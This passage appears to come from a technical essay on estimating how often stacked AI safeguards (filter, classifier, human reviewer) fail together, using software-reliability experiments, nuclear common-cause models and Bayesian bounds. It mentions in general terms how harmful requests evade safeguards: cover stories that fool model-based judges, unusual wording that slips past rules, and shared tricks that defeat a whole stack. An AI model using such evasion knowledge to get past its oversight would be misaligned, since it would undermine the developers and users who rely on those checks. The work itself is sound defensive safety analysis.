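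Adding safeguards helps less than it would if they failed independently. A third safeguard from the same population lowers the joint failure probability to 0.69%, compared with 0.0125% under independence. Each further safeguard then removes about 59% of the remaining failures, instead of 95%.

The model also weakens the argument from maximum entropy. Jaynes's principle requires the assessor to use everything known, and developers of AI safeguards know that some harmful requests are harder to detect than others. If the assessor knows the separate failure rates for easy and hard requests, the highest-entropy distribution has the safeguards failing independently within each group. Averaged over all requests, that gives a joint failure rate of 1.69%, compared with the 0.25% the same principle gives when the assessor ignores difficulty.

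The result is an average over all the pairs that separate teams might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It also assumes that the two draws are separate, which isn't true of safeguards built on the same base model. Those may overlap more than the result implies.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

N-version programming aims to make software more reliable through separate development. Several teams write the same program from one specification, every version runs on each input, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it now that language models have made programs cheap to write. The approach comes from hardware, where duplicate parts can greatly improve reliability because they wear out independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy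 for Improving Reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues accepted this for physical wear but cautioned that it does not carry over directly to software, which fails because of design mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

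The programs were reliable, and six of them never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Dependence varied widely between pairs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed 936 times, including on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed. This is worst-case dependence, whereas under independence the two would probably never have failed together. Another pair failed together 15 times, compared with about 11 expected under independence.

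Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the student programmers' knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, as one would expect if the programs failed together because some parts were harder than others.

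Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the programs were classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

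Knight and Leveson replied that this study counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as happened repeatedly in their own experiment. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Eckhardt's group also rejected independence in the NASA experiment, which used 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics favoured.

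The critics were right that the programs were small and the programmers mostly inexperienced, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. But these objections do not justify assuming independence by default, since nobody produced an experiment in which a better process made failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial common failures.

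The same data count against assuming the worst. Knight and Leveson reported that when three programs voted, the majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million, while the average single program failed on 700. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on about one in a million. Redundancy made the system roughly 17 times more reliable, but assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

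### Designs that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model covers safeguards developed in the same way. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to safeguards that developers deliberately build by different methods, a practice known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure probability becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

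The covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), is positive if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the safeguards fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose safeguard A is a language model that judges the intent of a request, and safeguard B is a set of fixed rules that flag technical terms. A convincing cover story may fool the language model but still contain technical terms that the rules can catch. Unusual wording may get past the rules but leave the intent obvious to the language model.

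| Type of request | Share | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Unusual wording | 10% | 1% | 41% | 0.41% |
| Other | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.09% |

Both safeguards again fail on 5% of requests, but they now fail together on only 0.09%, about a third of the 0.25% expected if they were independent. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore be cautious for this stack, so it is not always the most optimistic assumption.

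However, a small group of requests that are hard for both safeguards can remove this advantage by turning the covariance positive. Suppose that another 2% of requests, taken from the "other" group, combine a cover story with unusual wording, and that each safeguard fails on 41% of them. The joint failure probability rises to 0.43%, which is above the product of the two new failure rates, 0.34%. Ghanem points out that the covariance cannot be negative if some common difficulty makes both safeguards more likely to fail.

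A more modest result needs no assumption about which requests are hard. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a stack that uses one safeguard of each type fails no more often than two single-type stacks do on average. This is a good reason to choose different methods when there is no evidence that one is better, but it does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

Developers who want credit for forced diversity therefore need to show which requests defeat each method. Using different teams, programming languages or suppliers is weak evidence, because the same requests may remain difficult. Hardware designers look for causes that could disable several components together and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson observed that these designers do not rely on chance to make duplicate designs differ.

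### When a test finds no correlation

A developer might test two safeguards on the same requests, find no significant correlation between their failures, and conclude that their failure probabilities can be multiplied. If the true correlation is exactly zero, the two safeguards are independent, because each one either fails or succeeds. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* that the joint probability of two yes-or-no events follows from their individual probabilities and their correlation. Quantities that can take many values may be strongly related even when their correlation is zero, and Ferson and colleagues list the belief that they can't be among the common myths of risk analysis.

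A test on a limited number of requests cannot show that the true correlation is zero. Suppose a developer tries 200 harmful requests. The filter misses 10 and the classifier misses 20, with one request missed by both. Independence predicts exactly one shared miss, so the correlation in the sample is zero. But only the 10 requests that the filter missed show how often the classifier fails when the filter does, and the classifier missed one of them. The 95% confidence interval for the classifier's failure rate on such requests runs from 0.25% to about 45%.

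A test this small would usually miss even a serious overlap. If the classifier failed on 30% of the requests that got past the filter, the joint failure probability would be three times the product of the individual failure probabilities. With 10 such requests, a standard significance test would detect this only about a third of the time.

The developer can still use the result to bound the joint failure probability. With one joint failure in 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of about 2.8%. This is well above the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the individual failure rates, but clearly below the worst-case figure of 5%, and it requires no assumption about dependence. Reporting this limit is more informative than reporting that the correlation was not significant.

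Even a large test measures safeguards only on the kinds of requests it contains. Yang found no significant correlation between fixed rules and AI judges on a combined collection of agent actions. But on a separate third-party collection, where every safeguard missed most cases, the same kind of pairing was only midway between complete overlap and independence.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software requires, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Aviation regulators, for example, interpret "extremely improbable" as no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, far beyond what anyone can test. AI safeguards usually aim for much lower reliability, so a developer can often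 test them together directly and has much less need to assume anything about their dependence.

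## Common-cause factors as a middle course

A nuclear power station may have two or three identical pumps, any one of which can cool the reactor. The pumps sometimes fail together, perhaps because a technician made the same mistake when servicing each one, or because debris clogged every intake. Engineers estimate what share of failures has a common cause and use it to calculate the probability that all the pumps fail together. Assuming independence would ignore these shared causes, while assuming that every failure disables the whole set would contradict decades of operating records.

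### The beta-factor model

The American engineer Karl Fleming proposed the simplest model of this kind in the mid-1970s. It divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a shared cause, and assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause.

Suppose two identical pumps each fail on 1% of demands, and a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both (β = 0.1). The shared cause then disables both pumps on 0.1% of demands. Each pump also fails independently on 0.9% of demands, and these failures coincide on about 0.008%. The pair therefore fails on roughly 0.11% of demands, eleven times the 0.01% that independence predicts. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, so when components are reliable, even a small β can account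 for most joint failures.

AI safeguards rarely fail equally often, so the model needs some adapting:

1. Let c be the probability that a shared cause defeats every safeguard on a demand. The best safeguard fails whenever this happens, so c cannot exceed the smallest single failure probability. Set c = β × min(p₁, …, pₙ).
2. On the other demands, safeguard i fails for its own reasons with some probability rᵢ. Its overall failure probability must still come to pᵢ, so pᵢ = c + (1 − c)rᵢ, which gives rᵢ = (pᵢ − c)/(1 − c).
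3. Assume that these remaining failures are independent of each other. The joint failure probability is then

P = c + (1 − c) × Π[(pᵢ − c)/(1 − c)]

In the running example, the filter is the best safeguard, failing on 5% of demands. With β = 0.1, c is 0.5%, and the remaining failures coincide on another 0.08% of demands. The total is about 0.58%, nearly six times the value under independence and about a ninth of the worst case.

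| β | Joint failure probability | Successes per 100,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.58% | 584 |
| 0.2 | 1.07% | 1,070 |
| 0.5 | 2.53% | 2,530 |
| 1 | 5.00% | 5,000 |

When β is 0, c is zero and the formula reduces to the product of the failure rates. When β is 1, c equals the filter's whole failure rate, so the filter has no failures of its own, the product is zero, and the result is the worst case. Eslamimehr's common-cause limit has the same structure but uses failure rates in the absence of the shared cause, whereas this version uses the overall rates that a developer would normally measure.

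The joint failure probability cannot fall below β times the best safeguard's failure rate. At β = 0.1, adding other safeguards to the best one can therefore reduce the failure probability at most tenfold. In the example, a fourth safeguard that misses 10% of requests would lower the joint failure probability only from 0.58% to 0.51%. If the safeguards were independent, it would cut that probability tenfold.

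The formula can understate the joint failure probability when a developer improves one safeguard and leaves β unchanged. Suppose better training halves the filter's failure rate to 2.5%. With β still at 0.1, the formula also halves c, and the joint failure probability drops to 0.29%. But if the training only corrected mistakes specific to the filter, the shared cause is as common as before and the true figure is 0.54%. After such a change, the assessor should hold c constant until a test shows that the shared cause has become rarer.

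### Shared causes that spare some of the group

Many shared causes disable part of a group and leave the rest working. The multiple Greek letter model handles this with one factor for each further component. β becomes the share of a component's failures that also disable at least one other component, γ is the share of those that disable at least two others, and so on through the alphabet. (This γ has nothing to do with the probability for which Eslamimehr uses the same letter.)

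The alpha-factor model counts events. For a group of m components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail, so an analyst can calculate it directly from an incident database. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, give the conversion back to a single component. The share of its failures that belong to events disabling the whole group is

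mαₘ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)

The factors of 2 and m are there because an event that disables several components counts as a failure of each.

For groups of three components in American nuclear data, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses starting values of 98.1% for events that disable one component, 1.44% for two and 0.47% for all three. By the conversion formula, about 4.2% of any one component's failures also disable at least one other, but only 1.4% disable all three. An analyst who used β = 0.042 in the simple model would treat every shared failure as total, and so overstate the probability of complete failure from a shared cause threefold.

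In an AI stack, too, a shared weakness may defeat only some of the safeguards. Suppose the filter and the classifier run on the same base model, and a weakness in that model defeats both on 2% of requests but has no effect on the human reviewer. If all other failures are independent, the three safeguards fail together on about 0.45% of requests. Under the simple model with c = 2%, the weakness would also defeat the reviewer, and the joint failure rate would be 2.05%. A developer who knows which safeguards share a component can estimate this rate more accurately than by using a single β for the whole stack.

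### Where the values come from

Nuclear engineers estimate these factors from past events. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of such events for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with records going back to 1980. An event counts as common-cause only if two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate within a short period, from a single shared cause, and equipment outside the group did not cause it. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* gives the estimates as both alpha factors and Greek-letter values.

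Ma and Kvarfordt's generic estimate, based on data from 1997 to 2015, is that 2% of failure events in a pair of components disable both. The earlier estimate, based on data from 1991 to 2005, was 4%. These shares correspond to β values of about 0.04 and 0.08. The pump estimates they revised in 2022 ranged from 0.4% to 2% for pairs.

Newer data contradict the observation in NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modelling common causes, that β varies little from one type of component to another. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, found that starting values specific to pumps and generators were 40–70% below the generic ones, while those for valves were 20–100% above and those for strainers two to three times higher. Factors for environmental causes such as debris, fire and extreme temperatures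 were two to three times higher than the generic ones, and those for faults internal to a component were about 50% lower.

If any nuclear component resembles the safeguards in an AI stack, it is probably the strainer, which keeps debris out of cooling water. The strainers in one system usually filter the same water, and the safeguards in an AI stack all have to check the same request or the answer to it.

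The process industries often use a checklist instead of event counts. IEC 61508-6, part of the international standard for electronic safety systems, awards points for measures such as physical separation, different designs, staff training and analysis of past failures. The total score determines β for a pair of devices. In the 2010 edition the values are:

| Score | Logic units | Sensors and final elements, such as valves |
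|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

For larger groups, the standard adjusts the result. If any one of three devices is enough, it halves β, a rough allowance for causes that disable only two. The points come largely from engineering judgement, and their annex covers only hardware-related common causes.

Without that adjustment, the table's β values of 0.5% to 10% would give the three AI safeguards a joint failure probability between 0.12% and 0.58%. A developer who took β from this table would therefore never get a figure above about an eighth of the worst case, however much the safeguards had in common. The little evidence from AI systems suggests much higher values of β. The 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found between agents on the same model corresponds to a β of roughly 90% or more, which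 is far above the table's maximum of 10%, even allowing for the difference between agents and safeguards.

### What the model needs from AI safeguards

Common-cause factors derived from pumps and valves apply to groups of similar components. The NRC describes the components in a common-cause group as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one base model fit that description fairly well, but an input filter and a human reviewer do not. There is also no population of filter-and-reviewer pairs from which to take an average.

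Estimating these factors also requires a record of events, and even the nuclear industry has few recent ones. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events in US plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, two of which disabled a whole group. The decline is good for safety, but they warn that estimates will become harder and may need a new method. Idaho planned its next update for 2026, using data from 2011 to 2025.

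When there are very few events, the estimate mostly reflects the value the analyst started with. Ma and Kvarfordt first estimated that 0.57% of start failures disable both turbine-driven feedwater pumps, but they had mistakenly included plants with only one such pump, where a common-cause failure is impossible. Once they removed those plants, five remained, with no start failures in 15 years, and the estimate rose to 2.05%, which is the generic starting value. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a group of four components with 36 failure events, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. The estimated share of events that disable all four is 0.1% or 2.5%, depending on the starting assumption.

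Software makes this harder still. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed 636 events that potentially involved digital equipment in US plants between 1997 and 2023. The cause was unknown in 61% of the software-related events and 88% of the hardware-related ones. They concluded that analysts need better records of devices, causes and numbers of demands before they can routinely estimate reliability, as they do for conventional hardware. An earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory review, which they cite, found 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures among 97 digital events. That proportion is far above the 2% for pairs of conventional components, but the sample may exaggerate it because plants report these events for their significance to safety.

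Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, found no consensus on how to model the reliability of nuclear software. They describe a 2021 industry proposal that avoids the problem by assuming that a shared software fault is certain to make the entire digital system fail, and calculating how much the risk to the plant increases. They object that this can understate the safety gained by replacing analogue equipment, which is much the same complaint that critics of worst-case crediting make. In response, they developed methods to estimate the probability of software failure.

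AI developers can test far more easily than nuclear operators, since nobody can run a pump through thousands of realistic emergencies. A developer who has tested the whole stack on enough harmful requests no longer needs a β for those requests, because the tests directly measure how often all the safeguards fail together. Records from normal operation are less useful for AI than for nuclear plants, because a pump's failure to start is obvious, while a harmful answer that gets past every safeguard may go unnoticed.

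Historical values also apply only if the causes of failure stay much the same. The nuclear estimates pool 15 years of data, yet the generic value halved between successive data sets. AI developers replace models and retrain classifiers within months. Moving a filter onto the same base model as the classifier could immediately raise β sharply, and records from the earlier version would not show the increase.

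Finally, β for AI safeguards depends as much on who is sending the requests as on how the developer built the safeguards, because people can study how to make them fail. The demands on a pump do not change in this way. Suppose a trick that defeats all three safeguards appears in 0.5% of harmful requests, as in the example with β = 0.1. The trick then spreads online until it appears in 5% of them, while the safeguards perform as before on everything else. The filter's failure rate rises to 9.3%, the joint failure probability rises to 5.1%, and β rises to 0.54, although nobody has changed the safeguards.

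### Varying the factor

An assessor who is unsure of β might repeat the calculation with several values and report the spread of results. *Varying Correlation Coefficients Can Underestimate Uncertainty in Probabilistic Models* (Scott Ferson and Janos Hajagos, 2006) shows the limits of this approach. Analysts who do not know how two quantities relate often run a model with correlations from −1 to +1 and treat the results as the full range of possibilities. But dependence can take forms that no single coefficient captures, and some of these give more extreme results than a correlation of −1 or +1.

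Suppose two quantities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that they add up to at least 1.5 is 12.5% if they are independent and 25% if they are perfectly correlated. But if, whenever one is above 0.5, the other equals 1.5 minus the first, the sum is exactly 1.5 half the time. The chance is then 50%, twice the figure for perfect correlation.

The problem is milder for a stack, because each safeguard either fails or works. Varying β from 0 to 1 in the running example gives every joint failure probability from 0.1% to 5%, which includes the worst case. It leaves out values below 0.1%, where the safeguards cover each other's gaps, but omitting these errs on the side of caution. However, an assessor who tries only values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, because those are common in engineering, will report a probability between 0.15% and 0.58% and may mistake this range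 for the whole uncertainty.

Fitting β to pairs of safeguards can also go wrong, because the same overlap between pairs is compatible with many patterns in larger groups. Lagos and Ávila (2026) were able to set 31 different failure models to the same pairwise beta factor in their study of repair policies, *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*. In the running example, fitting β to pairs that look independent gives a β of 0 and an estimate of 0.1%, but the true figure could be 0.5%.

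The beta-factor model can also overestimate joint failures when the overlap comes from hard demands. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model, a β of 0.31 reproduces the 1.69% overlap between two safeguards. With that β, the beta-factor model predicts that three such safeguards fail together on 1.57% of demands, but the true figure is 0.69%. The estimate is too high because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard, whereas each safeguard in the example had a 59% chance of stopping a hard demand.

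This overshoot does not depend on the particular numbers. Let θ be the difficulty of a demand, and r the failure rate that the fitted beta-factor model assigns when the shared cause is absent. Because (θ − r)²(1 − θ) is never negative, its average over all demands cannot be negative, which puts an upper limit on the average of θ³, the probability that three safeguards fail together. The beta-factor model reaches that limit exactly. If safeguards are interchangeable and fail independently once the difficulty is fixed, a β fitted accurately to pairs will therefore not underestimate the risk that a larger stack fails together. This is not guaranteed for a filter, a classifier and a reviewer when different requests are difficult for each.

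### A stated factor against a hidden one

Defenders of common-cause factors can reply that multiplying failure probabilities also assumes a β of zero, without stating it. Someone who puts β = 0.1 in a safety case has to explain where that value came from, and a sceptical reader can substitute another and recalculate.

Stating a value for β also gives developers a prediction to test. In the running example, β = 0.1 implies that the classifier misses about 19% of the requests that get past the filter. Of the 50 such requests in a test of 1,000, it should miss about nine, compared with five if the two failed independently. Fifty requests are too few to distinguish reliably between those rates, but enough to show that a chosen β is far too low. If the classifier missed 20, the best estimate of β would be about 0.34, and the joint failure probability for all three safeguards would be about 1.8%.

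This argument is a good reply to anyone who multiplies failure rates without comment, but it has less force against worst-case crediting, which also states its β openly, as 1, and needs no event data. Any value between 0 and 1 needs a justification, and AI safeguards do not yet have a record that could provide one. Using values from pumps or a hardware checklist makes a figure look as if it were based on experience with AI safeguards when it is not.

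A regulator could still choose a middle value as a matter of policy. Setting β at 0.5 would give the example stack a failure probability of 2.5%. Until the developer produced test results, the other safeguards together could be credited with no more than halving the best safeguard's failure probability. Britain's nuclear regulator imposes a comparable limit on claims for systems exposed to common-cause failure. A regulator that chose 0.5 would have to defend it as a choice about how much unproven credit to allow, since the data do not favour it over 0.3 or 0.8. An assessor who wants an estimate would need to consider all of these values and judge how likely each is.

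## Bayesian priors over dependence

A Bayesian assessor who does not know β starts with a prior, which gives each possible value of β a probability based on what they know before testing. Averaging the joint failure probability over the prior gives the assessor's probability that the next harmful request will get past every safeguard.

In the running example, a uniform prior on β between 0 and 1 gives an average joint failure probability of about 2.5%. A prior centred on 0.1, with 95% of its weight between 0.013 and 0.26, gives about 0.6%. A prior that puts a 10% chance on worst-case dependence and a 90% chance on independence also gives about 0.6% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%).

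Both priors give 0.6% because they have the same mean β, 0.1. Under the beta-factor formula, the joint failure probability rises almost linearly with β, so its average over the prior is about 0.1% plus 4.9% times the prior's mean. Until someone tests the safeguards together, this estimate reflects little more than the assessor's opinion about β.

Two priors with the same average can also differ in ways that matter to a regulator. Suppose the highest acceptable joint failure probability is 0.5%. The assessor who considers only the two extremes puts the chance that the stack exceeds this limit at 10%. Under the prior centred on 0.1, the chance is about 50%.

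### Updating on tests of the whole stack

Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each possibility by the probability it gave to the test result. Suppose a developer sends 100 representative harmful requests through the stack and none gets past all three safeguards. Under worst-case dependence, the chance of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Under independence it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. The belief in worst-case dependence therefore falls from 10% to

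(0.1 × 0.006) / (0.1 × 0.006 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.07%

The same test has much less effect on the other priors:

| Prior | Average before testing | Average after 100 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| Every β equally likely | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Centred on β = 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% worst case, 90% independence | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A hundred clean demands are strong evidence against a joint failure rate of 5%, but they barely help distinguish 0.6% from 0.1%. The assessor with the two-point prior becomes confident of independence only because that prior excluded every rate in between. More tests gradually reduce the disagreement, and after 1,000 clean demands the three averages lie between 0.1% and 0.25%.

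A developer can also calculate a confidence limit from the tests alone, without a prior. It takes 59 demands without a joint failure to bring the 95% upper limit just below 5%. With fewer demands, the limit is no tighter than the one already set by the filter's own failure rate. Lowering the limit to 2.5% takes 119 demands without a joint failure, 0.5% takes 598, and 0.1% takes 2,995. If one joint failure occurs, the 5% limit takes 93 demands and the 0.1% limit takes about 4,740.

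These counts assume that the test requests resemble real ones, which may not hold once attackers adapt their requests to the safeguards. They also assume that the trials are independent. If the 59 requests are rewordings of one request, they may all succeed or fail together, in which case the test gives little more evidence than a single trial. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports earlier findings that even small departures from independence between trials can matter significantly. The tester must also recognise every failure, which for an AI system means judging correctly whether each answer was harmful.

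Recording each safeguard's failures, as well as whether the whole stack failed, helps assessors bound the joint failure rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, considered two programs that fail on 0.1% and 0.05% of demands. Their prior made every joint failure rate from zero to the worst case equally likely. If 10,000 demands produce ten failures of one program, five of the other and no joint failures, the assessor can be 95% sure that the joint rate is below 0.018%. An assessor who knew only that the system never failed would have a 95% bound of 0.029%.

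Their calculation also showed that if neither program fails during the test, the estimated probability of joint failure rises. The same happens with the filter and the classifier. At least one of them fails on 10% of requests if one safeguard's failures all fall within the other's, but on 14.5% if they fail independently. Twenty requests that both safeguards handle correctly are therefore 2.8 times as likely under complete overlap, and an assessor who gave complete overlap a 10% probability would raise it to 24%. This happens because the calculation treats the failure rates of 5% and 10% as certain. In practice, a test with no failures should make the assessor suspect that the requests were too easy or that the measured rates were wrong.

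### Sets of priors

Troffaes and colleagues called the variation in results across standard priors "somewhat alarming". To address this, they update a set of priors and report the lowest and highest resulting estimates.

In their version of the alpha-factor model, the analyst gives a range for each factor's expected value and a range for a learning parameter, s, which works like the number of past observations behind the prior. The top of the range for s is the number of single-component failures the analyst would need to see before halving their highest probability of a multiple failure. The bottom is the number of multiple failures they would need to see before halving their lowest probability of a single-component failure. The researchers found a top of 10 and a bottom of 1 reasonable. Their example has four components and 36 failure events, none of which disabled all four. With that range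 for s, the estimated share of failure events that disable all four is between 0.014% and 0.109%.

The range can be narrow when the data are more informative. Another example, with invented but realistic figures, involved two power lines that supply the same customers. National statistics suggested that 10% to 20% of failures affect both lines, but three of the 11 local failures did. The calculation gave a range of 0.19 to 0.24 double failures a year.

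The method builds on work by the statistician Peter Walley. The most cautious version of his approach fixes only s and allows every possible expected value. An assessor could apply it to the share of the filter's misses that also get past the classifier and the reviewer. Before testing, that share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the joint failure probability could be as high as the worst case of 5%. If 50 requests get past the filter and none of them gets past both other safeguards, the highest estimate of the share falls to s/(50 + s). With s = 10, the highest estimates are 17% for the share and 0.83% for the joint failure probability. With s = 2, they are 3.8% and 0.19%.

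This comes close to what a regulator would want from a rebuttable default, since it starts at the worst case and moves away from it as evidence accumulates, at a rate set in advance. The regulator would have to choose s, and that choice changes the result here by a factor of more than four. Troffaes and colleagues found that the usual value of 2 made their estimates fall too fast when a type of failure had never occurred, which favours the higher figure.

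### The least favourable prior

Researchers at City University in London developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend a few statements about a system but not a complete prior. The method considers every prior consistent with those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who will state only a confidence level, for example 90% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The least favourable prior consistent with this statement puts 90% of the weight on a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 and the other 10% on failure on every demand. The expert must then expect failure on about 10% of demands, a result that is useless for most purposes.

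A stack does better because it cannot fail more often than its best safeguard. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, where pfd stands for probability of failure on demand, asked assessors for one number. This is their doubt, d, that the safeguards are "not worse than independence", meaning that they fail together no more often than the product of their failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo studied two safeguards, but the same reasoning gives a limit for any number:

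P(all fail) ≤ (1 − d) × (p₁ × … × pₙ) + d × min(p₁, …, pₙ)

With d = 10%, this gives 0.59%, the same as the two-point prior. The two-point prior is therefore the least favourable one for an assessor who is 90% confident that the safeguards are no more likely to fail together than if they were independent.

The least favourable prior changes after testing. A joint failure rate of 5% would almost certainly have shown up in 100 demands, so weight placed there adds little to the estimate after a clean test. A rate of 1.1% would produce a clean result about a third of the time. Putting the 10% doubt at 1.1% leaves 3.8% of the weight there after the test and raises the average failure rate to 0.14%, compared with 0.10% when the doubt is placed at the worst case. Assuming the worst before a test can therefore give too favourable an estimate afterwards. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational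 Testing* (2020) notes that no single prior is the worst for every question, and shows that using the wrong one can produce optimistic results.

An assessor who specifies less of a prior usually needs more testing. Salako and Muhammad compared two assessors who want a probability of about 99% that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. The first considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and needs to see 4,602 demands handled without failure. The second takes only three probabilities from that prior, for failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. This assessor assumes nothing about how probability is distributed within each range and needs 46,861 demands without failure.

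### Safeguards that may have no faults

Some safeguards, such as the server-side refund limit in Srivastava's example, are simple enough that they may contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that an assessor can multiply two probabilities for a stack that includes such a safeguard, even without knowing how failures overlap. The first is pA, the share of demands on which an ordinary safeguard A fails. The second is pB, the probability that safeguard B is not perfect, where perfect means that it would never fail however long it ran.

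1. The stack can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. If B is imperfect, assume that it fails whenever A does, so that it adds no protection.
3. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. When A fails on a particular demand, this gives no information about whether B has a fault.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most pA × pB.

If the model refuses 95% of attempts to obtain an excessive refund, and there is a 2% chance that the server's check has a fault, the limit on the stack's expected failure rate is 5% × 2% = 0.1%. The arithmetic is the same as for independent safeguards, but pB is the probability that the check has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. In effect, the assessor has a two-point prior, with 98% of the weight on the stack never failing and 2% on the worst case, in which it fails on 5% of attempts. The 0.1% is the average over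 that prior.

An assessor's beliefs about A and B may still be linked. If A fails in a test, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the system was supposed to prevent, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for shared mistakes of this kind and assume that they make the system certain to fail. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

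where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for the two probabilities when there is no shared mistake. For the safety-critical systems they had in mind, they suggested a C of one in 100,000.

The argument does not help with the filter, the classifier and the reviewer, because all three are known to fail. A single failure in testing rules out perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the developer must then replace the safeguard entirely. The argument suits fixed limits on what a model can do, such as spending caps or permissions, for which a developer might have a formal proof and extensive tests. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the analysis to "quasi-perfect" safeguards.

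### The worst case as a maxmin rule

Conservative inference has a counterpart in decision theory. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for a person who cannot settle on one prior. Someone who satisfies them acts as if they had a set of priors and chose the action whose lowest expected utility under any of those priors is highest, a rule called maxmin expected utility. Salako and Muhammad describe their method as a special case of a closely related rule, in which the only two actions are accepting the software and rejecting it.

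The expected harm from accepting a stack grows with the average joint failure probability, so under the maxmin rule the prior with the highest average determines the verdict. If the set contains only one prior, the rule is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If it contains every prior that puts at least 90% of its weight on joint failure rates no worse than independence, the highest average in the running example is 0.59%. If the assessor excludes no priors, the set includes one that is certain of worst-case dependence, and the highest average is 5%. The maxmin rule therefore reduces to worst-case crediting when an assessor knows the single failure rates and will not rule out any belief about how the failures overlap.

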